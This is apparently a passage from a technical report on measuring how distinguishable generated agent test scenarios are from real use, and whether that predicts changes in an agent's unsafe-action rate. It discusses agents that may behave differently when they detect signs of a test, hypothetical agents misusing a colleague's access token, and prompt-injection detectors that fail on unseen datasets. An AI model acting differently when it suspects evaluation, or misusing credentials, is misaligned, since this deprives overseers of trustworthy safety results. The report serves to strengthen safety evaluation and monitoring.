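Classifiers can also tell apart texts from the same source by traces of how they were processed. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examines web-text datasets used to train language models. Three of them, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, come from the same public archive, and their makers removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways. A small language model trained as a classifier still identified which of the three a single text came from with 74.8% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 87.4%, while two researchers averaged 63%.

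Language models reproduce such fingerprints from their training data. Mansour and Heckel had three models, each trained on a different collection of web pages, write texts starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original web pages attributed 89.2% of the generated texts to the right collection, compared with 89.8% of the web pages themselves.

Each model also has a recognisable writing style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier that identified which assistant wrote a response with 97.1% accuracy. GPT-4o favoured words like "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured phrases like "according to" and "based on".

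Classifiers can tell models apart better than chance even when the models were trained on identical data. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) describes three models that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. A classifier identified the right model 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, although the three had similar scores on six reasoning tests. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the classifier's success mostly to differences in word frequencies, which they think are unlikely to cause significant practical problems.

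### Scenarios from one family of generators

How easily a classifier can tell two generators apart depends on how closely they are related. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for pairs of generators, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Texts compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two assistants from different companies | 97.2% to 99.9% |
| Two sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5 | 63.1% to 85.5% |
| One model with two ways of choosing each word | 50.0% to 59.6% |

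If one family of models writes all the generated scenarios, a provenance classifier can succeed just by recognising that family's prose. Write a scenario as (s, n), where s is the situation it describes and n is everything else, such as wording and layout. Discarding n cannot increase the total variation distance, so

TV(G_s, R_s) ≤ TV(G, R),

where G_s and R_s are the distributions of situations in generated and real scenarios. The left side can be zero while the right side is close to 1. A generator could thus reproduce the situations of real use perfectly, and a classifier might still score 97% from the wording.

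Changing settings within the family will not close a large gap. For two generators G₁ and G₂, the triangle inequality gives

|TV(G₁, R) − TV(G₂, R)| ≤ TV(G₁, G₂).

The highest accuracy for two ways of choosing words, 59.6%, corresponds to a distance of about 0.19. If scenarios generated with one way of choosing words are at a distance of 0.90 from real use, scenarios generated with the other are at least 0.71 away. This calculation assumes that Sun and colleagues' classifier was close to the best possible and that scenarios vary about as much as chat replies do. But a small distance can still matter. In the SynAE experiments, changing only the generator's temperature changed the agents' success rates considerably.

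A developer who tests a provenance classifier on a held-out generator should choose one from another model family. If the training set contains scenarios from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, testing on scenarios from the 32-billion version is too easy, because Sun and colleagues' classifier could barely tell the two models' outputs apart (63.1% accuracy). A safety test meant to be independent of an agent's training scenarios should also use a generator from another family.

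Fine-tuning a model on another model's output also transfers that model's fingerprints. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on replies written by Llama and another on replies written by Gemma, and a classifier then separated the two copies' output with 98.9% accuracy. An agent fine-tuned on trajectories from one model family will probably write like that family. Its trajectories in real use may then look more like the generated ones, even though the scenarios differ as much as before.

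### How to check for superficial cues

A developer can remove a suspected cue from both sets, retrain the classifier and see how far its accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy may fall only because the altered text is unfamiliar to the classifier. The two text studies used several such checks.

| Text given to the classifier | C4 or FineWeb (chance 50%) | Five assistants (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|
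| Original | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| Formatting or special characters removed | 72.4% | 95.1% |
| Word frequencies only | 63.5% | 85.5% |
| Formatting only | – | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 79.5% to 83.2% | 91.4% |
| Paraphrased, with little formatting | 66.0% | – |
| Summarised in one paragraph | – | 58.1% |

A cue can be informative on its own even if removing it barely lowers accuracy. Among the five assistants, removing special characters, including all formatting marks, lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, yet formatting alone was enough for 73.1% accuracy. The cues overlap, so when one is removed, the classifier can use another. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare the search for superficial cues to Whac-a-Mole for this reason.

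For agent scenarios, four kinds of check are useful.

- *Mask names, formatting and length.* Replace people, companies, file paths and dates with placeholders, strip the formatting, and cut texts to the same length. If generated scenarios contain more names, the number of placeholders becomes a new cue, so it needs checking too.
- *Retrain on single components.* As well as scoring requests and tool results separately, train classifiers on details such as formatting or timestamps. A high score on timestamps alone points to the logging software.
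- *Paraphrase both sides.* Have a third model rewrite the messages in both sets. Rewriting only the generated ones would add the third model's fingerprint to one side. The enlarged DataComp images show how serious this can be, since a fully trained network separated them from the originals with 95.4% accuracy. Paraphrasing is unsuitable for code and tool results, which it could break, and it may remove a terse or confusing style that affects the agent.
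- *Inspect the top features.* Train a simple linear classifier on word counts and list the words with the largest weights. For six public models, Suzuki and colleagues' list included heading marks for Mistral and fragments of Chinese characters for Qwen2. Such a list can be far from complete, as the linear classifier scored 49.2% on these models and a neural network 85.0%.

If accuracy falls to chance after masking, the masked features probably accounted for the differences this classifier could detect. Accuracy that stays high may still reflect superficial differences, because summaries and paraphrases preserve patterns such as how much detail a model includes.

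### Pruning a benchmark until the cue disappears

A developer can delete the items that are easiest to classify from superficial cues, instead of editing them. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) does this to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The benchmark's current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The classifier had to identify true answers rather than the source of a text, but superficial cues pose the same problem.

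The classifier used only six features of each answer, and no information from the question: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, its average word length and how often it repeats words. It reached an AUC of 0.715, mostly because true answers contain more negations. Some benchmarks with machine-written answers had stronger cues. MedHallu pairs a reference conclusion from medical research with a false answer written by a language model, and the same six features gave an AUC of 0.821. On HaluEval QA the AUC was 0.973, largely because false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3.

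The pruning method has four steps.

1. Train the classifier and measure its AUC on held-out pairs.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues. For each feature f, let β_f be the classifier's weight and Δ_f the standardised difference between the pair's true and false answers. The score is the sum of |β_f| · |Δ_f| over the features for which the pair differs in the same direction as the benchmark does on average.
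3. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain, and repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
4. Put back any removed pair that does not raise the AUC above the limit.

This left 476 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. Namjoo and colleagues then ranked 14 openly available language models on the full and the pruned benchmark, and the rank correlation was 0.915. Deleting pairs at random can also change the order, so they repeated the comparison with 50 random subsets of 476 pairs. The average correlation with the full benchmark was 0.961, with a standard deviation of 0.034. Pruning therefore changed the ranking little more than random deletion would have, which suggests that the cue, though easy to detect, had little visible effect on the order of the models. A rank correlation would not reveal an effect that raised every model's score by a similar amount.

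The cue mattered more when the benchmark was used for training. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers, built on the features of existing language models, to recognise true answers. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedging and length typical of true ones. Training on the pruned benchmark instead of the full one raised accuracy significantly for five of the nine. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below chance. On 131 naturally written pairs, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine.

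The simple six-feature classifier got every reversed pair wrong, whether it was trained on the full or the pruned benchmark. An AUC of 0.528 on the benchmark therefore did not mean the classifier had stopped using the cues.

Pruning can remove content along with the cue. A true answer to a question about a misconception often naturally starts with "No". The method kept only 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition. If a developer pruned generated agent scenarios until a classifier could no longer use urgency, few urgent scenarios might remain, even though some real users are in a hurry.

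### Irrelevant cues that change behaviour

A detail unrelated to the task can still affect a safety result if the agent treats it as a sign of a test. In the invented example at the start, the company's name, Meridian Health, does not affect whether the agent may use a colleague's token. But an agent that has seen many generated companies with similar names might behave more carefully when it sees this one. The name would then change the agent's behavior, so it would not be a superficial cue in the sense used here.

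People are poor judges of which details an agent could notice. Liu and He's volunteers did far worse than even the smallest network. The reversed TruthfulQA pairs also show that classifiers can learn to depend on an incidental cue in their training data. Neither experiment involved an agent reacting to signs of a test, but both are reasons not to dismiss a cue just because it looks trivial.

Masking can therefore show what a classifier uses, but a low score after masking does not make the original scenarios safe to rely on. Testing whether a cue affects the agent requires a controlled experiment like those described earlier. For the company name, an experimenter could replace the names in a random half of the scenarios with names from real repositories and change nothing else. If the agent misuses the token in 10% of scenarios with the original names and 20% with the new ones, about 200 scenarios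 in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

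## Whether separability predicts how an agent's results will change

Swapping company names in a random half of the scenarios shows whether that one cue affects an agent, but a developer would rather know how all the differences together will change its results. If an agent acts unsafely in 1% of generated scenarios, the developer cannot calculate from separability how far from 1% the rate in real use will be. Experiments on other kinds of model have found a moderate and unreliable connection between separability and changes in results.

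### A limit on how far the unsafe rate can move

Take a fixed agent and let f(x) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that it acts unsafely in scenario x. Its unsafe rate on each set is the average of f over that set. With g(x) and r(x) as the probabilities of scenario x under the generator and in real use, the rates differ by

E_R[f] − E_G[f] = Σ [r(x) − g(x)] · f(x).

Only scenarios that are more common in real use make a positive contribution. The sum is therefore largest if the agent always acts unsafely in those scenarios and never in the others, and it then equals the total variation distance. The same argument with G and R exchanged covers a fall in the rate, so

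|E_R[f] − E_G[f]| ≤ TV(G, R).

If the distance is 0.12 and the agent acts unsafely in 1% of generated scenarios, the rate in real use is at most 13%. The change in the rate is also at most the distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest values of f, so the limit is tighter when f varies little. In the earlier example of tidy and messy repositories, the distance was 0.89 and the misuse rate was either 2% or 20%. The rate could change by at most 0.18 × 0.89, or 16 percentage points, and it rose by exactly that much, from 2.2% to 18.2%.

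The developer needs an upper bound on the distance to use this limit, but a provenance classifier with accuracy a gives only a lower bound, 2a − 1. At 56% accuracy the distance could be 0.12, 0.5 or 0.9, so 13% is not a safe ceiling. Collecting more scenarios does not remove the problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions.

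High accuracy is no more informative about the agent. At 95% the distance is at least 0.90, so the limit allows an enormous change in the unsafe rate but does not require any change at all. The density ratio w(x) = r(x)/g(x) shows why. If every kind of real scenario sometimes occurs among the generated ones, then

E_R[f] − E_G[f] = Cov_G(w, f),

the covariance of w and f over generated scenarios. The unsafe rate rises only if the agent tends to behave worse in the scenarios that the generator produces too rarely. A classifier's accuracy reflects how much w varies, but it contains no information about f.

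### The Ben-David bound

Total variation distance counts every difference between two sources, including those to which no agent would respond. Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that counts only differences on which two models could disagree. In their setting, a model h gives a yes-or-no answer to each input, such as whether to use a credential, and each source has its own rule for the right answer. Write ε_G(h) and ε_R(h) for the model's error rates on generated and real scenarios, and H for the family of models that h belongs to. With probability at least 1 − δ,

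ε_R(h) ≤ ε_G(h) + ½ d(G, R) + 4 · √( [2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)] / m ) + λ.

The four terms on the right are as follows.

- *Error on generated scenarios, ε_G(h).* The developer can estimate this from the test.
- *Divergence, d(G, R).* Take two models from H and measure how often they disagree on the generated sample and on the real one. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two frequencies, over all pairs of models in H.
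- *Sampling error.* Here m is the number of unlabelled scenarios from each source, and v is the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. More flexible families need more data.
- *Joint error, λ.* This is the lowest total of ε_G and ε_R that any single model in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves the joint error λ. On real scenarios, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is higher on real scenarios than on generated ones by at most half the divergence d. On generated scenarios, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on real scenarios is therefore at most its error on generated scenarios, plus ½ d, plus λ, which is the sum of the errors of h* on real and generated scenarios.

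A developer cannot estimate λ from unlabelled scenarios, because λ depends on the correct answers in real use. With enough of those answers to estimate it, the developer could measure the agent's error in real use directly and would not need the bound.

The sampling term can also make the bound uninformative. Linear rules over 1,600 word frequencies have a VC dimension of 1,601. With 10,000 scenarios from each source and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is about 7.1, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 98 million scenarios from each source. A language model is far more flexible than a linear rule, so it would need even more.

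Even with unlimited data, the bound is useless when separation is nearly perfect. Suppose H contains the provenance classifier's rule and a model that always outputs "no". These two disagree wherever the classifier labels a scenario "generated", so half the divergence is at least 2a − 1, where a is the classifier's accuracy. If the accuracy is 95% and an agent has a 2% error rate on the test, the upper bound on its error rate in real use is at least 92%. At 100% accuracy, the bound exceeds 100% and so excludes no possible error rate.

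Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, with clothing reviews as the target. They estimated the divergence with a linear classifier trained to tell source reviews from target reviews, acknowledging that this gives a lower bound where the theorem needs an upper one. They left out λ because it was small for this task. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance term alone was well above one half, and they did not use the bound as a numerical forecast. The estimate was still useful for ranking sources, because more distant sources led to higher error.

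Reducing separability can also increase λ. Sicilia and colleagues warn that this can happen when a network learns to hide where its inputs came from. Suppose every generated scenario states that the team shares its access token, every real one states that the token is private, and the scenarios are otherwise alike. The sources are perfectly separable, but an agent that reads the rule can be right every time, so λ is 0. If the developer deletes the rule from both sets, no classifier can separate them, but agents also lose the information they need. Every agent must then treat the two alike and be wrong about one of them, so λ is 1.

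### Three cases where separability misleads

The table shows three invented cases. In each, the best possible provenance classifier gives a poor indication of how the unsafe rate changes.

| Difference between the sets | Best possible accuracy | Unsafe rate, generated | Unsafe rate, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A footer that the agent ignores | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Rare scenarios missing from the generated set | 51% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
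| Identical text, but different right actions | 50% | 0% | 30% |

In the first case, the simulation software adds a line with its version number to the end of every scenario. The sets are otherwise alike, so this line alone makes the total variation distance 1. The agent behaves the same with or without the line, so its unsafe rate stays at 1%. As with the company names, the developer would have to test this rather than assume it.

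In the second case, 2% of real scenarios have the agent find a colleague's token while the user is offline, and the generator never writes this situation. The agent always uses the token there, and it acts unsafely in 0.1% of all other scenarios. Its unsafe rate in real use is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%,

about 21 times the rate on the test. The distance is only 0.02, and the change of just under 2 percentage points almost reaches the limit that this distance sets. With 1,000 held-out items from each source, even the best classifier would score about 51%, and it would almost never reach the 51.8% needed for significance. Running the agent on 300 real scenarios would expose at least one unsafe action with a probability of 99.8%.

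The limit applies to the difference between two rates, but a safety team often cares about their ratio. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, but the absolute error was only 34 cases per 100,000 replies. A total variation distance of 0.0004 would allow an error of that size.

The third case returns to the earlier example, in which one company lets the agent use a deployment token, another does not, and neither rule appears in the text. The agent uses the token in 30% of scenarios at either company, so its unsafe rate rises from 0% at the first to 30% at the second. A limit on error rates therefore needs a term for the difference in rules. In lecture notes, Tian (2024) gives a version that adds the average difference between the two sources' right answers to the total variation distance. Calculating that difference requires knowing the second company's rule.

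### Predicting lost accuracy from separability

Bounds describe the worst case, so separability could still predict how results usually change. *To Annotate or Not?* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) tested this on two language tasks. The first was to decide whether a review is positive or negative, using reviews from 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp and the film site IMDB. Training on one of these 23 sources and testing on another gave 506 combinations. The second task was to label each word's part of speech, with 8 sources and 56 combinations.

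1. Train the task model on one source.
2. Measure how well a provenance classifier separates that source from several others for which labels exist, and how much accuracy the task model loses on each.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the two.
4. Measure separability for a new, unlabelled source and read the predicted loss from the line.

They tried the proxy A-distance on the text and on the task model's last internal layer. They also tried the fall in the model's average confidence in its own answers, which doesn't require a provenance classifier. The baseline always predicted the average loss. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

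| Prediction based on | Sentiment | Part of speech | Sentiment, with source tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss only | 5.20 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| Separability of the text | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| Separability of the model's last layer | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.60 |
| Fall in the model's confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |

Using the separability of the text to predict how results would change halved the prediction error for sentiment, but did worse than the baseline for parts of speech. Using the separability of the model's last layer helped a little for parts of speech. That layer may be more informative than the text because it keeps mostly the information the model uses for its task.

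The last column comes from an experiment much like the footer case. Elsahar and Gallé started every text from the training source with one tag and every text from the new source with another. The provenance classifier then separated every pair perfectly, so the fitted line could only predict the average loss for each pair. The last layer also became uninformative overall, although deeper models were less affected, perhaps because their upper layers had learned to ignore the tag. Confidence predicted the loss about as well as before. A developer whose generators all score an AUC of 0.99 has the same problem, because the scores vary too little to predict differences in the agent's results.

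The method needs labelled data from sources other than the new one. Elsahar and Gallé found that about three labelled sources were enough for acceptable predictions. The relationship between separability and lost accuracy also differed between trained models, so a line fitted for one model may not fit another.

#### Later comparisons

*Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 distance measures across 130 combinations of sources and three tasks. The third task was to find the names of people, places and organisations. The table gives correlations between three of the measures and the loss of accuracy.

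| Measure | Part of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

With a correlation of 0.43 to 0.54, the proxy A-distance accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation in lost accuracy. No measure was best on all three tasks, and a simple comparison of word frequencies did better than a trained provenance classifier on two of them. These figures also depend on the assumption that the right label for a given text is the same in both sources, which excludes the third case above.

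Image researchers have asked a related question, in which the two sources stay the same and the model varies. *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether, among many models trained on labelled images from one source, those with the least separable internal features are the most accurate on a second source. Across all training methods, the correlation was 0.44, 0.56 and 0.89 on three benchmarks.

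VisDA2017, the benchmark with the lowest correlation, is the closest to the problem of generated scenarios because its models are trained on computer-made images and tested on real photographs. The correlation varied by training method from 0.58 to −0.81, and was lowest for models trained only on the computer-made images. Among those models, the ones with less separable features were usually less accurate on photographs. Across the whole collection, the model with the least separable features was 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

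Another method trains a network to make the two sources look alike. Its accuracy on photographs peaked early, while the features of the two sources still differed, and then declined. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to photographs moving towards the wrong categories as the features came to overlap. Sicilia and colleagues describe the same danger, in which separability falls and the joint error rises.

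### Attack detectors and the leave-one-dataset-out test

Research on attack detectors is closer to agent safety. These classifiers check an agent's input for harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails, web pages or tool results). *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect the malicious ones.

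Ordinary cross-validation divides the whole collection into five parts and tests the detector on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the detector on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets for this test, which left 17. The detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. With three other models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

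The datasets were easy to tell apart. A provenance classifier identified the correct dataset out of 18 with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% by chance. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many components meant to be easier to interpret. Its accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations that the main detector used.

A detector can classify some prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they come from, because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. But the gap also appears in other datasets. Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison between detectors trained with and without prompts from the same dataset. The two columns of accuracies come from different samples of each dataset.

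| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Some of the lost accuracy could come from a badly placed cut-off, since the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets. But this doesn't explain the largest gap, on jayavibhav, where moving the cut-off from 0.5 to its best value improved a standard measure of detection by less than one point.

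#### What high separability predicted

The high separability of the datasets correctly indicated that cross-validation would overstate performance on new data, but it was a poor guide to how much. An AUC of 0.912 is well above chance, so the detectors had learned much more than how to recognise datasets. The gaps also ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points, even though the collection as a whole was highly separable.

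Fomin does not report how recognisable each dataset was, so readers cannot check whether separability correlates with the gaps. But safeguard, the dataset with the smallest gap, must have been fairly recognisable. The provenance classifier was 96.6% accurate overall, which means it made about 3,600 mistakes. Even if all of them had been on safeguard's 8,236 prompts, it would still have identified more than half of that dataset.

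The outcome also depended on which model's activations the detector used. When InjecAgent, whose attacks arrive in tool results, was left out of training, the detector built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both detectors were tested on the same prompts, so a score based on the text alone could not have predicted the difference.

#### Fixes that failed

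Fomin tried seven standard remedies, which changed the leave-one-dataset-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Four reweighted datasets, attack types or classes in training, and none of those four improved the results. Training the detector against a provenance classifier improved the results by 0.4 points, but its effects on individual datasets varied widely between runs. The largest gain, in an experiment with Gemma-3-27B, came from removing 22 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets.

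The most harmful remedy was Fomin's removal of the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one left-out dataset of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Overall, it fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to also remove some of the information that identifies an attack.

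Searching for individual shortcuts did not explain the gap either. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama detector, 14 lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out of training. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

#### Using the test for agents

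The leave-one-dataset-out test measures transfer directly, without a provenance classifier. A developer with scenarios from five generators could train an agent on four, test it on the fifth, and compare its unsafe rate with the rate on fresh scenarios from the first four. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in results between tests that resembled the training scenarios and separate audits.

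The result depends on how different the left-out set is. Fomin warns that the test understates the problem when datasets share methods, and five generators from one model family probably would share them. In Fomin's study, leaving out a whole category of attack lowered accuracy by a further 2.6 points on average, and accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For an agent, the most useful set to leave out is a labelled set of real scenarios.

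### What a study of agents would need

None of these studies relates separability to an agent's safety scores. Elsahar and Gallé, Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all measured accuracy on a narrow task, and Fomin tested detectors that monitor an agent's input. The experiments with more realistic audits recorded both realism and behaviour, but revising the audits also changed the situations the agents faced.

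A direct study would run one agent on a reference set and many other sets of scenarios, measure how separable each set is from the reference set, and test whether separability correlates with the difference in the agent's unsafe rate. If the true correlation were about 0.5, as in the text studies, the study would need about 29 independent sets for an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if some sets came from related generators. Estimating an unsafe rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 labelled trajectories, so 29 sets would require more than 43,000. The separability scores would also have to differ clearly between sets, which may mean using a deliberately limited classifier or the agent's internal activations, as Elsahar and Gallé did with their task models.
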